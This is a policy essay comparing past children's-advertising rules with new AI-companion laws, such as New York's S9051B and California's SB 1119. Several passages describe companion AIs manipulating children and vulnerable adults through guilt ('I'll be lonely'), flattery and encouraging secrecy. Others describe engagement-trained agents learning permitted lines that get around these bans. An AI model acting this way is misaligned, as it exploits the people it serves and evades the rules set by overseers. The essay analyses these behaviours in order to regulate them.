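Under the settlements, the companies had to say clearly in every commercial that the call cost money and that children must get permission. Each call had to open with a warning that told children without permission to hang up, then give them at least five seconds to do so for free. If parents had no way to block the calls beforehand, the company had to arrange for the phone bill to mark each one "CHILD CALL" and for parents to get a one-time refund. The orders state that notices alone do not give parents reasonable control.

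The spoken warning was an odd remedy because it relied on children to hang up just after they had reached Santa Claus. FTC staff evidently had doubts about relying on it. In their *Comment of the Staff of the Bureaus of Economics and Consumer Protection* (1991), written the same month the orders became final, they advised that children generally can't understand accurate information about cost, much less act on it responsibly. They recommended adding protections that did not depend on the child, such as number blocking and a clear way to dispute charges. Of 126 numbers the staff sampled from their complaint files, 16 had drawn complaints about unauthorized calls by children.

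A third company, Phone Programs, at first refused to settle, saying that it already warned children and gave the price, but it settled in 1992. That year Congress went further than the FTC had by barring companies from advertising such lines to children under 12 unless the service was educational. The FTC included the ban in its 900-Number Rule in 1993, and the Los Angeles Times' *FTC Adopts Strict Rules for 900 Numbers* (1993) predicted that it would end the Santa lines that appeared every Christmas.

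The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule Pursuant to the Telephone Disclosure and Dispute Resolution Act* (1998) treats an advertisement as directed to children if reliable figures show that more than half its audience is under 12. If they don't, the FTC considers where the advertisement appeared and its subject, characters, language and tone. A commercial starring the Easter Bunny during a cartoon would probably count as directed to children, even if many teenagers were watching. The rule also forbids companies to direct the paid telephone service itself at children under 12, a ban still in the regulations in July 2026.

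Kidvid's staff had considered judging advertisements by their content but decided that too many products appealed to both younger and older children. The outcome in 1992 was probably different because the restriction was much narrower. Kidvid would have removed all advertisements, and the income from them, from the programmes it covered. The 900-Number Rule removed only one kind of advertisement for one kind of service, so adults lost very little.

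This time, the argument about parents favored a rule, because they could not refuse a purchase that had already happened when the bill arrived. Even someone who thought kidvid absurd could support a rule that gave parents back the decision whether to buy.

But the harm in these cases was financial. Nobody at the FTC claimed that it was wrong to use a beloved character to keep a child on the line, and a company that charged nothing could have told stories all evening without breaking the rule. Time with a free companion adds nothing to a phone bill, so this precedent addresses financial harm better than it addresses a child's attachment to the companion.

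### What the industry did by itself

American advertisers also have their own watchdog, the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU), whose voluntary guidelines include not exploiting children's credulity. Beales reports that CARU handled more than 100 cases and inquiries a year, and argues that self-regulation can go further than the government because the First Amendment doesn't restrict it.

Industry self-regulation has a mixed record. Shortly before the phone-line settlements, CARU found that two out of three advertisements for 900 numbers in children's programmes broke its guidelines. The industry had a suitable standard, but most of the companies ignored it. Self-regulation has worked better under pressure. When the FTC checked in 1999, only half of alcohol companies were following their own code on youth audiences. Compliance reached 99 percent by 2003, after the agency published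 its findings and recommended stronger self-regulation.

### Bans in Quebec and Sweden

Since 1980 Quebec has banned commercial advertising directed at children under 13, which is roughly what the FTC could not do. To decide whether an advertisement is directed at children, officials consider the product, how the advertiser presents it, and when and where the advertisement appears, not just children's share of the audience.

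A toy company challenged Quebec's ban on advertising to children, and in 1989 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban by three votes to two in *Irwin Toy v. Quebec*. The majority relied partly on the FTC staff's 1981 report. A finding that had produced no rule in the United States helped justify a ban in Canada, which suggests that the FTC staff were too pessimistic about remedies, or at least that their difficulties were partly specific to the United States.

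Some evidence suggests that the ban has had an effect. In a study published in 1990, Marvin Goldberg compared English-speaking and French-speaking children in Montreal. The English-speaking children watched more American television and so saw more commercials. They recognized more toys and had more children's cereals at home. The two groups also differ in culture, so advertising may not explain the whole gap.

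Tirtha Dhar and Kathy Baylis tried to deal with that problem in 2011 by comparing changes in spending between households the ban should have affected and households it should not have. They estimated that the ban made affected households 13 percent less likely to buy fast food in a given week. They concluded that such bans work only where media markets don't overlap, because a child who can watch a foreign channel still sees the commercials.

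Sweden has banned television advertising aimed at children under 12 since 1991, and it bars prominent characters from children's programmes from appearing in any commercials. But in 1997 the European Court of Justice ruled that Sweden could not apply its ban to channels broadcasting from other member states, and some channels reached Swedish homes from Britain. This makes any effect of the ban hard to measure, and there seems to be no evaluation as careful as the Quebec studies.

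### The European rule on urging children to buy

The European Union took a narrower approach in its 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The directive bans advertisements that directly exhort children to buy a product or to persuade their parents to buy it for them. The ban applies to the form of the message, so nobody has to prove that a child misunderstood it. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the ban to an advertisement for the online game *Runes of Magic*, which urged players in informal language to improve their armour and weapons.

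That makes the rule easier to enforce than kidvid would have been, but also easier to avoid, because an advertiser can make a child want something without telling her to buy it.

The same directive has a broader test that resembles the ordinary-child standard. If a company could foresee that a practice was likely to affect a clearly identifiable group whose members are vulnerable because of age, credulity, or mental or physical infirmity, regulators judge the practice by its effect on an average member of that group. The test can therefore protect children and some adults who have trouble recognizing persuasion.

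### Stealth advertising online

The FTC's staff returned to the subject in September 2023 with *Protecting Kids from Stealth Advertising in Digital Media*, which covered advertising that blends into videos, games and influencers' posts, with no commercial break to set it apart. The staff's first recommendation was to keep advertising distinct from other content, essentially what the FCC had told broadcasters in 1974. They also suggested clear notices when a product appears, an icon that children could learn to recognize, education for children and parents, and better controls on platforms.

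The paper is advice and creates no new rule. JD Supra's *No Silver Bullet*, a commentary on it, calls the main recommendation circular and says the staff never settled what "blurred" means. The word could cover advertising that children cannot distinguish from the content around it, or almost any advertising they see. The criticism is fair. A television station could put something between a cartoon and a commercial, but when a vlogger cooks a sponsor's fish sticks, the programme is also the advertisement.

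### Are the age limits arbitrary?

Critics can object that all these rules rest on psychology that researchers still dispute. The kidvid staff first focused on children under eight and later on children six and under. Studies in which preschoolers answered by pointing to pictures have reached opposite conclusions depending on how many pictures the children could choose from. The laws also differ from one another.

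| Rule or proposal | Children covered |
|---|---|
| Kidvid's ban on all advertising (1978) | Under 8, later 6 and under |
| Quebec's advertising ban (1980) | Under 13 |
| Sweden's television ban (1991) | Under 12 |
| Phone-line settlements (1991) | 12 and under |
| 900-Number Rule (1993) | Under 12 |

Part of this disagreement is about policy rather than psychology. A legislature that wants to protect children until most of them understand advertising will choose a lower age than one that wants to protect them until nearly all do. The Canadian court found the evidence strongest for children six and under, but held that Quebec could reasonably set a higher age when the science on older children conflicted.

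The objection is also stronger against some rules than others. It is serious for a total ban, which takes truthful advertising away from everyone below the cutoff age. It matters less for the toy cases, because the FTC had to consider only what a child would expect a particular toy to do. It hardly applies to the phone lines, because parents would get the bill even if their 11-year-old understood exactly what Teleline was selling.

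Better research could also lead to higher age limits, because understanding an advertisement may protect children less than was assumed when the limits were set. The FCC objects to host selling partly because children trust the characters who do the selling, and a child may keep trusting a favourite character for years after learning what a commercial is.

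## What do the new companion laws require?

The rules on children's commercials and phone lines covered messages that companies recorded in advance. A companion agent composes each reply during the conversation, so nobody can review it before a child hears it. According to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), American states have nonetheless passed a series of companion laws since 2025, while Congress has done little. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026.

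These laws regulate up to four things: the notices a companion gives, dangerous content such as encouragement of suicide, behavior that imitates a relationship, and the pursuit of engagement.

| Law | Notices | Dangerous content | Relationship-like behavior | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's first law (2025) | At the start and every three hours | Crisis referrals | – | – |
| California's SB 243 (2025) | AI notice, plus a break reminder every three hours for known minors | Crisis referrals, limits on sexual content for known minors | – | – |
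| Most other state laws (2026) | AI notice, with varying timing | Crisis referrals, limits on sexual content for minors | Measures against emotional dependency in minors | Measures against devices such as points and rewards for minors |
| New York's S9051B (2026) | – | Bans promoting self-harm or drug abuse, and sexual content, for minors | Bans claimed emotions, flattery and more for minors | Only where it overrides safety guardrails |

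California's second law, SB 1119, doesn't fit these columns because it mainly regulates how companies assess risks to children.

### Notices and crisis referrals

New York's first companion law took effect in November 2025. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Nationwide Wave Ahead?*, the law covers systems that simulate a lasting human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Operators, the companies that provide these systems, must refer users in crisis to help. At the start of a session and at least every three hours, they must also remind users that they are talking to an AI. A child who talks to a companion for half an hour each night would never reach the three-hour reminder.

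New York's rules apply to users of every age. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, adds duties toward users the operator knows are minors. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* lists three: telling minors that they are talking to an AI, reminding them every three hours to take a break, and taking reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. An earlier draft also addressed engagement by requiring operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

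By September 2026, twelve states had companion laws. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve require an AI notice and a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm. All but New York's and Rhode Island's also include protections for minors, which generally require "reasonable measures" against emotional manipulation, dependency and manipulative ways of increasing engagement. Nine of the twelve laws take effect in 2027, so nobody knows yet how courts will interpret "reasonable".

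The laws differ in ways that matter for users who can't recognize persuasion. Washington requires companies to prevent their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human, whatever the user's age. That rule would have covered the question Thongbue Wongbandue asked "Big sis Billie". Several other states forbid the claim only when the user is a minor. Connecticut forbids offering a companion to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. That test depends on what the chatbot could do rather than how hard the company tried to prevent it.

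Most of the laws also leave out chatbots with narrow functions, such as a limited feature in a video game. McQue (2026) reported in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies were trying to write the safety rules to exempt some of their key products.

### New York's list of banned behavior

New York's second companion law, S9051B, goes much further. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots almost exactly like the bedtime toy, which simulate sadness when young users put them aside so that guilt keeps the users talking.

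The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature that operators may not provide to users under 18. The table shows the seven most directly related to influence, with invented examples.

| Clause | What it bans | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Suggesting that the companion is human, alive or has human emotions | "I get sad when you go." |
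| (b) | Stating or implying a personal or professional relationship, or a role as an authority figure | "I'm your best friend." |
| (c) | Personal opinions and emotional appeals, even if the user asks for them | "Please don't leave me." |
| (d) | Flattery or sycophancy | "You're the cleverest person I know." |
| (e) | Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | "Are you lonely tonight?" |
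| (f) | Using health or personal information from an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago | "Did that girl tease you again today?" |
| (j) | Encouraging secrecy, isolation or not seeking help | "Let's keep this between us." |

A toy that tells a child it will be lonely without her breaks clause (a) and probably clause (c). The attorney general would not have to prove that the child misunderstood the reply, that it kept her awake, or that anyone at the company intended it. The European ban on directly urging children to buy is similar in this respect. It also does not matter whether the reply came from training or from a character's description.

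The law covers any generative AI system that a person can talk or write to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". This includes general-purpose chatbots and, on the law's wording, talking toys, as well as apps sold as friends. The duty falls on whoever provides the system to the user, so a toy maker that rents its language model from another company is responsible for what the toy says. The law exempts systems for internal business use. It also exempts systems for customer service and for research or technical assistance, but only if they can't respond on other topics.

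Legislators broadened the clause on flattery before the bill passed. The final law bans any flattery, whereas an earlier version, quoted in objections by the technology trade association CCIA (2026), applied only when a chatbot put flattery ahead of the user's safety.

The memory limit in clause (f) is stricter than the "twelve-hour rule" it is sometimes taken for. Within a session, a companion may use what a child said in the past twelve hours. In a new session, it may not use any personal information from the old one, even if only ten minutes have passed. The law doesn't define a session. It also restricts the use of information but not its storage, so a company may keep a record that its chatbot may not use.

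Clause (f) covers health and "matters personal to the user" that the operator acquired from the user. This clearly includes a child's fears and secrets, but it is less clear whether it includes a log showing that she stays ten more minutes whenever the toy asks. An agent would need that kind of record to learn which children respond to pleading, so a narrow reading would leave out some of the information most useful for manipulating them.

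### Credulous and unthinking minors

Clause (g) bans deceiving minors about a companion's "mechanical and non-sentient nature". The law counts an output as deceptive if it tends to deceive minors, "including, but not limited to, credulous and unthinking minors". That wording echoes older New York consumer-fraud cases, where courts protected "the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous".

The phrase protects more children than the FTC's ordinary-child standard does. It covers a seven-year-old who believes her toy is alive, even if she isn't typical of her age. It also covers teenagers who don't know that a chatbot is a machine, which addresses the objection that most teenagers do.

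However, the definition applies only to clauses (g) and (h). Clause (g) covers deception about what the companion is, but not about why it behaves as it does. A toy could truthfully tell a child that it is a machine without mentioning that its maker earns more when she keeps talking. Clause (h) lets the attorney general ban other features that deceive minors or simulate companionship. The attorney general could probably use it to address that omission, but the legislature did not address it directly.

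### The engagement clause

Only clause (k) mentions engagement. It bans outputs that optimize engagement in a way that overrides the companion's safety guardrails. The law doesn't define those guardrails or require one for when a user says goodbye, so a company may keep rewarding its model for minutes of conversation as long as the replies avoid what the other eleven clauses ban.

The laws would probably still allow some effective tactics. When a child says goodnight, a companion could reply "I just remembered a secret about dragons" without claiming feelings, flattering the child or using personal information. The reply resembles the fear-of-missing-out message that kept adults talking longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. A companion that the law bars from pleading could learn to use lines like this instead.

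In other states, the "reasonable measures" in most of the 2026 laws cover engagement devices such as points and rewards, whether or not those devices conflict with a safety rule. But these laws, too, regulate what the user encounters rather than the metric the company trains its model to increase. A Michigan bill that has passed one chamber may go further, since the Future of Privacy Forum lists it under both "user engagement optimization" and "training restrictions".

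S9051B's penalties could still affect training. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation, and the return of any profits from it. A court can also order a company to destroy data and any algorithm trained on it, but only if the company obtained the data unlawfully. Destroying the algorithm would remove a learned behavior more thoroughly than deleting one line.

### Adults under New York's law

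S9051B doesn't mention adults with impaired judgment, though its rules on age could protect some of them by accident. An operator may provide the banned features only to users it has verified are adults. A man like Wongbandue, who was 76, would therefore get the children's version until he proved his age. After that, the chatbot could tell him it had romantic feelings for him, though New York's first law would still require it to remind him it was an AI.

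### California's assessments and audits

California has taken a different approach in SB 1119, which became law in September 2026. From July 2027, an operator must complete a documented risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, covering the chatbot's design, configuration and operation for minors (official bill summary, CalMatters, 2026). Independent auditors then check whether the operator has complied, and the lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury. The law also removes SB 243's separate duties toward users known to be minors, including the three-hour reminders.

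Each substantial change requires a new assessment, which suits a product that keeps changing, as Meta's AI characters did. "Design" is broad enough to include the reward used in training, though the summary doesn't mention that reward. An auditor who asked for the training records could find out whether a company rewards its companions for engagement.

The public might never learn what the audits find. Earlier drafts required auditors to send every report to the attorney general, who would have published an annual report on the audits. Under the final version, the attorney general may obtain a report only for cause and must keep it confidential. Legislators also removed a provision for punitive damages and a general duty to ensure that a chatbot poses no unreasonable risk of certain harms to minors. Children who suffer actual harm from a violation can still sue, as can their parents, whereas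 New York's S9051B leaves lawsuits to the state's attorney general.

Brinsa contrasts the two states' approaches. California generally requires reasonable measures against harmful behavior, so a company that has assessed its chatbot and passed an audit can cite both as evidence in court. In New York, a careful process is no defence if the chatbot flatters a child.

### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act addresses vulnerability most directly. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort the person's behavior in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Because intent isn't required, the ban covers a habit that the system learned without anyone intending it. It protects adults with dementia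 as well as children.

The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on this ban, also from February 2025, give the example of a talking toy that keeps children interested by setting them increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture, in return for praise and digital rewards. The guidelines also cover the Act's separate ban on manipulative techniques, and say that a system can learn these from its training data or from human feedback. Marcus Williams and colleagues demonstrated the same process with simulated users.

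The requirement of significant harm is difficult to apply. A toy that makes a child climb a bookcase clearly meets it. A toy that makes her lose ten minutes of sleep probably doesn't, although it might if this happened every night for a year. S9051B sets no such threshold.

The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act on practices such as dark patterns and addictive design, and consulted the public in 2025. That November, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media, unless parents consent.

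China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. Unlike New York's law, the draft bars providers from making it a design goal to replace users' social contact, control their psychology or induce addiction. An emotional companion must also offer an easy way to exit and must not obstruct a user who wants to leave. After two hours of continuous use, it must remind the user to take a break.

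The Chinese draft also has separate rules for children and elderly people. A provider needs a guardian's explicit consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. It must encourage elderly users to name an emergency contact, and it may not simulate their relatives. But age alone doesn't reliably show which elderly users need such rules.

### Congress, the FTC and the courts

In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors nationwide and require companies to verify users' ages. Governors acknowledge that a federal law could reach further than any state's, but Levy reports that President Trump has dismissed concerns about AI and warned states not to regulate it.

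In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test their chatbots' effects on children and how they make money from engagement. The FTC issued the orders as part of an inquiry into the industry, without accusing any company of breaking the law. The companies' answers could still supply the evidence about training that is missing for most products.

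States can also sue under existing laws. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults. Such cases don't require a new definition of a companion, but they come after the harm has occurred.

### Objections to the New York law

Few people object to stopping a chatbot from encouraging suicide. The disagreement is mostly about the clauses on relationships, which cover things a good teacher or a kind stranger might say.

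Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Brinsa describes an example from the forum's analysis in which a chatbot says it is proud of a child for confiding in it. A court might see that as kind support or as the flattery that the law bans. CCIA pointed out that a ban on encouraging children "to self-isolate" could cover basic public health advice. Those words are still in the law, so a chatbot that tells a child with flu to stay at home might break it.

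The law applies to features that produce a banned output "at any point" in an interaction, so a company might be liable for a single stray reply. Even a careful company's model will produce some, because language models are unpredictable. A company could answer that the law bans "design features", and that one stray reply isn't a feature. The attorney general can issue rules that clarify this, and the $25,000 penalty is a maximum. But the law takes effect only two months after it was signed, which LaCasse calls a short turnaround in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

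The Future of Privacy Forum warns that if a child tells a chatbot about her peanut allergy and asks it the next day about a candy bar containing peanuts, the memory limit might stop the chatbot from using what she said to protect her. This is a serious flaw, because the law makes no exception for safety. The limit covers information acquired "from the user", so a chatbot could perhaps use an allergy that a parent had entered in its settings. A short exception for urgent health risks would be simpler, and would only slightly weaken the protection against companions that exploit what a child confides.

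CCIA argued that the bill would effectively eliminate AI tutors that adapt to each pupil, creative writing tools, and special education tools that use emotional engagement to motivate learners. The Business Council of New York State said in a memo, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, that the bill would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential technology.

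Both groups were criticizing earlier versions. The text that CCIA quoted banned outputs that simulate companionship in general, whereas the final law leaves the attorney general to identify further features of that kind. A tutoring chatbot can still explain fractions, and a record of which sums a child got wrong is not obviously a "matter personal to the user". But the final law also bans implying a professional relationship or an authority figure's role, which could be a problem for a tutor. Clause (a) covers fictional characters, so the law may also rule out role-play, and a history lesson in which the chatbot speaks as Abraham Lincoln could be illegal.

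Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) argues, in support of the law, that general-purpose chatbots shouldn't be exempt because conversations about schoolwork can turn personal. The law's exception for research assistance fits that argument, since it covers only chatbots that can't move on to other topics. The robot tutors that Gordon, Park and their colleagues tested were similarly limited to a lesson. It's less clear whether the law would allow the robots' encouragement, some of which could count as flattery.

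CCIA wanted the law to cover only children under 13, the age limit in the federal law on children's online privacy. It argued that a 16-year-old researching a school project uses the internet very differently from a 7-year-old playing games. That is true, and a ban on unprompted questions about feelings makes more sense for the 7-year-old.

But a limit of 13 would have excluded Sewell Setzer, who was 14 when he died, and Adam Raine, who was 16. It would also have largely missed apps like Character.AI, whose minimum age was already 13. In Kim and colleagues' study of 11- to 15-year-olds, those who preferred the warm chatbot tended to be more anxious and isolated. A better answer to CCIA's objection might be to replace the law's single list for everyone under 18 with rules that vary by age. The bans on pleading and secrecy could apply up to 18, and the ban on opinions could end earlier.

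**Age checks and privacy.** To keep offering the banned features to adults, an operator has to check the age of everyone who uses them. The Business Council (2026) raised privacy and security concerns about an earlier version of the bill. These concerns are reasonable, because people tell companions things they would not want linked to their identity.

The law requires operators to offer more than one method of age assurance, including at least one that doesn't require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They must delete the information immediately after the check and may not use it for anything else, except where other legal requirements apply. A user's own statement of age counts only if she says she is a minor. An operator can avoid age checks by removing the banned features for everybody. An adult who doesn't want to prove his age can use the children's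 version, but it lacks the flattery and the memory, and some adults value a companion's memory highly.

According to CCIA, the law could push minors toward foreign or unregulated companions. The law applies to companies outside New York, but the state may find it hard to collect penalties from a small developer abroad, as with most rules about products sold online. How serious this problem would be depends on how many children would look for another companion if a familiar one became less affectionate, and nobody seems to have measured that.

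Both business groups also wanted New York to see how its 2025 law worked before adding another. That law consists mainly of notices and crisis referrals, so New York would learn little about flattery or pleading even if the law succeeded completely. Gluck sees the new law as part of a shift from basic disclosures to regulating how chatbots are designed. The Future of Privacy Forum observed that the 2026 law bans unprompted emotional questions for minors, even though the 2025 law treats such questions as one of the traits that define a companion.

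Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says the law's vague wording raises First Amendment concerns. Both sides can cite Supreme Court decisions. In 2011 the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that children have free speech rights and that games are protected like books. In 2025 it let Texas require age checks on sexual websites, but that decision concerned material that states may already keep from children.

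Much depends on whether a companion's "I'll be lonely without you" is more like a line in a story, which the Constitution protects, or a manufacturer's false claim about its product, which governments have long been able to punish. In the Setzer case, Judge Conway said in 2025 that she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech, and the settlement left the question open.

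Some clauses would be easier to defend than others. A companion that tells a child it is alive makes a false claim about a product, much like the commercial in which a toy horse stood up by itself. The ban on personal opinions is harder to justify because it covers even opinions that don't mislead or harm anyone. The state would have to explain, for example, why a chatbot may not tell a 17-year-old which of two novels is better. The law allows a court to strike down one clause and keep the rest, so the ban on pretending to have feelings could survive even if the ban on opinions did not.

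## Which safeguards should carry over?

Each advertising rule depended on assumptions about what children understand and how television or the telephone worked. A rule can carry over to companion agents if those assumptions still hold, or if regulators can rewrite it so that it no longer depends on them. The toy that says at bedtime that it will be lonely is a hard case for these rules, because it sells nothing, adds nothing to a bill and says only one short sentence, which no adult hears.

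### Labels and separation

The rule on separating commercials from programmes relied on a boundary that a child could notice. It still suits paid advertisements inside a chatbot, but it can't work for a companion's plea that it is lonely, because the plea is part of the same conversation as the dinosaur facts before it.

Lawmakers have kept the label but changed it to tell users that the speaker is an AI, as the EU's AI Act has required of chatbots since August 2026. Most adults already know this. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, at least 98 percent of each group knew they had talked to an AI, including the group that saw no label. Nearly 30 percent of that group falsely remembered seeing one. The label probably made no difference because people already knew they were talking to an AI, whereas a notice of the chatbot's purpose halved its influence. But the purpose notice didn't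 make people leave sooner. Those who saw it wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no notice (3.4 against 3.0), so a notice that protects people's opinions may not reduce the time they spend with a chatbot.

Children may have more to learn from being told what a robot lacks. In *Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities*, van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) had 144 Dutch children aged 8 and 9 spend about 12 minutes with a Nao robot that played a guessing game, told a story and danced. An adult sat beside each child and interrupted 14 times. She told half the children about human capacities that robots lack, explaining for example that a robot can only say what is in its computer. She told the others unrelated facts, such as which creatures appear in fairy tales.

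| Average rating from 1 to 5 | Unrelated facts | Told what robots lack |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| The robot is humanlike | 3.53 | 2.22 |
| The robot is similar to me | 2.74 | 1.89 |
| I trust the robot | 4.33 | 3.89 |
| I feel close to the robot | 3.89 | 3.75 |

The explanations changed what the children thought the robot was and made them trust it a little less, but they felt about as close to it as before. All the differences were statistically significant except the one in closeness. According to the University of Amsterdam (2021), van Straten sees this as an advantage because children might befriend a robot without anyone deceiving them about it. The closeness is less welcome if the robot pleads with a child to stay, because she may do so out of friendship even though she knows it is a machine.

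In a later experiment, *Transparent robots* (2023), the robot itself told children about its limits. Among 276 children aged 8 to 10, both trust and closeness fell. Children may take this information more seriously when it comes from the robot, or the larger study may have detected a small effect that the first one missed.

Neither experiment tested whether children stayed longer when the robot asked them to. Van Straten's robot also gave 14 explanations in 12 minutes, far more than any product would, and never contradicted them by claiming to have feelings. A toy labeled as AI contradicts its label whenever it says it is lonely.

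Reminders could also do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper in which Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that constant reminders could worsen the distress of isolated people who knowingly turned to a chatbot for company. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the two researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best.

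There is some evidence that plainer chatbots are less useful. In Kim and colleagues' study, 67 percent of the adolescents willing to use either chatbot preferred the warm one, and 14 percent preferred the one that mentioned its lack of feelings. They also rated the plainer chatbot as less helpful (3.88 against 4.29 out of 5). Kim and colleagues treat the two as equally helpful because that difference wasn't statistically significant, but it was larger than the difference in trust, which was significant.

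### Host selling and direct commands

Broadcasters could comply with the ban on host selling by having someone other than the show's character advertise the product. A company that makes AI companions can't separate the character from the sale, because it is selling the child's bond with that character. But the reason for the ban still applies, because children trust the character.

A rewritten rule could forbid a companion from using its relationship with a child as a reason to buy, subscribe or stay. The lonely reply would break that rule, but "Do you want to hear how the story ends?" would not. Someone would still have to judge cases in between, such as a toy telling a child who is about to leave how much it enjoys their chats.

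Europe's ban on direct exhortation works only when pressure takes a recognizable form. A regulator could extend it from buying to staying, so that a toy could not say "Don't go". But the rule would miss "I'll be lonely", because that is a statement. A copywriter has to think of a way around such a rule, while a learning agent can get around it without anyone trying. If a company blocks commands but keeps rewarding minutes of use, training will favor whichever permitted replies keep users talking. The ban is inexpensive and worth having, but it will work least well against the companies that train hardest on engagement.

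### Limits on time and charges

Limits on advertising time didn't depend on what a child understood, but they required advertising minutes that could be counted, and a companion that pleads with a child has no separate advertising minutes. The nearest equivalent is a limit on total use, or a fixed hour when the toy switches off.

If the toy switches off at eight whatever it says, pleading at eight cannot prolong the conversation or earn a reward, so training would not favor pleading at that moment. The agent might instead learn to plead earlier in the evening, or to use up the child's whole allowance every day. A company could also sell extra time. And a fixed limit could cut a child off while she is telling the toy about being bullied.

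Rules requiring parental consent to charges were designed for harm that appears on a bill. They could cover subscriptions, virtual gifts and paid messages almost unchanged, but they do nothing when a companion pleads with a user without charging anything. The principle behind them, that the FTC should tackle what parents can't control, applies more widely. Beales used it to argue against restricting cereal commercials, but it also supports regulating AI companion toys. These toys generate sentences as they speak, so a parent in the next room can't object beforehand.

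### The ordinary-child standard

An ordinary six-year-old would probably believe the toy when it says it will be lonely. As far as anyone knows, that claim is false, and it may change what she does, so regulators could treat it like a false claim in a toy commercial.

Dating apps involve adults, but they are closer to companionship. Chen and Hiniker describe apps that used messages such as "someone likes you" to bring people back or sell them subscriptions. Match Group, which used this tactic, came under a permanent FTC order restricting deceptive advertising.

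The standard would need two changes. The FTC could replay a commercial, but a companion may never give the same reply twice, so regulators would have to judge how often it makes such claims over many conversations. If the companion adapts its replies to a lonely six-year-old, regulators would also have to use other lonely six-year-olds as the comparison, since they may be easier to sway than most children of that age.

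Even then, the standard covers only deception, so it would not apply to a toy that says it has just remembered a secret about dragons and then tells it.

### A ban below a set age

The 1978 proposal failed largely because young children watched television alongside everyone else. A companion AI usually talks to one person at a time, so a company can give children a different version, or none, without changing what adults get. The remaining problem is finding out which users are children. AI toys nearly avoid this problem, because a company that advertises a talking teddy bear for three-year-olds doesn't need an age check to know who will use it.

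General chatbots need a way to estimate users' ages. The most widely used method that doesn't require identity documents is facial age estimation, in which software guesses a person's age from a photograph. NIST, the US standards institute, found in 2014 that the best program was wrong by 4.3 years on average. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), which reports on an Australian government-funded trial, found that the best systems were wrong by 1.3 to 1.5 years.

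Averages are a poor guide for people close to an age limit. Biometric Update, a trade publication, quotes the trial's warning about a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side, and a commentary pointing out that some 13- and 14-year-olds could pass for 16. Companies can add a buffer, for example by accepting people as adults only if they look at least 25. Under this "Challenge 25" rule, the best program in NIST's May 2025 results wrongly passed about 1.7 percent of minors, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The drawback is that many young adults must prove their age in another way.

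Buffers work less well for lower age limits, because a 14-year-old whom the software takes for 11 may have no driving licence to correct the mistake. The figures for younger children also vary a great deal:

- In NIST's results of October 2024, a program from the British company Yoti wrongly placed 8.3 percent of 8- to 12-year-olds above the age limit, the third-best result, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*.
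- Yoti's own tests correctly placed 99 percent of 6- to 12-year-olds under 13, as Biometric Update also reported. That group includes six- and seven-year-olds, who are easier to tell from teenagers.
- The Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group that reanalysed the Australian trial's data, says the trial recommended a system that would treat more than 40 percent of 10-year-olds as over 16. The analysis is preliminary and comes from a critic, but even one such system would be a reason to test each product separately.

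The Australian trial found some age-assurance systems less accurate for older adults, for people who aren't white, and for women and girls near the age limits. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* (2026) focused on facial estimation because the main problems it found were with access to training and testing data.

How much privacy users give up depends on the provider. Most providers in the trial kept no facial images, and two could do the whole check on the user's own device. But according to Biometric Update, some were building tools that would let police, regulators or coroners retrace how a person had proved their age. Such tools require records that an age check doesn't need, and few people would want those records linked to what they tell a companion AI.

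An age check also verifies only the person who takes it, and a child may be using her mother's phone. A ban for children would stop the toy from pleading with a six-year-old, though she would also lose any good it might do her. It would add no protection for adults with impaired judgment, such as Thongbue Wongbandue, who would have passed any age check.

### Changing what the agent learns from

Advertising regulators never had to ask how a commercial had learned its lines. With companion agents, they can intervene before the agent says anything.

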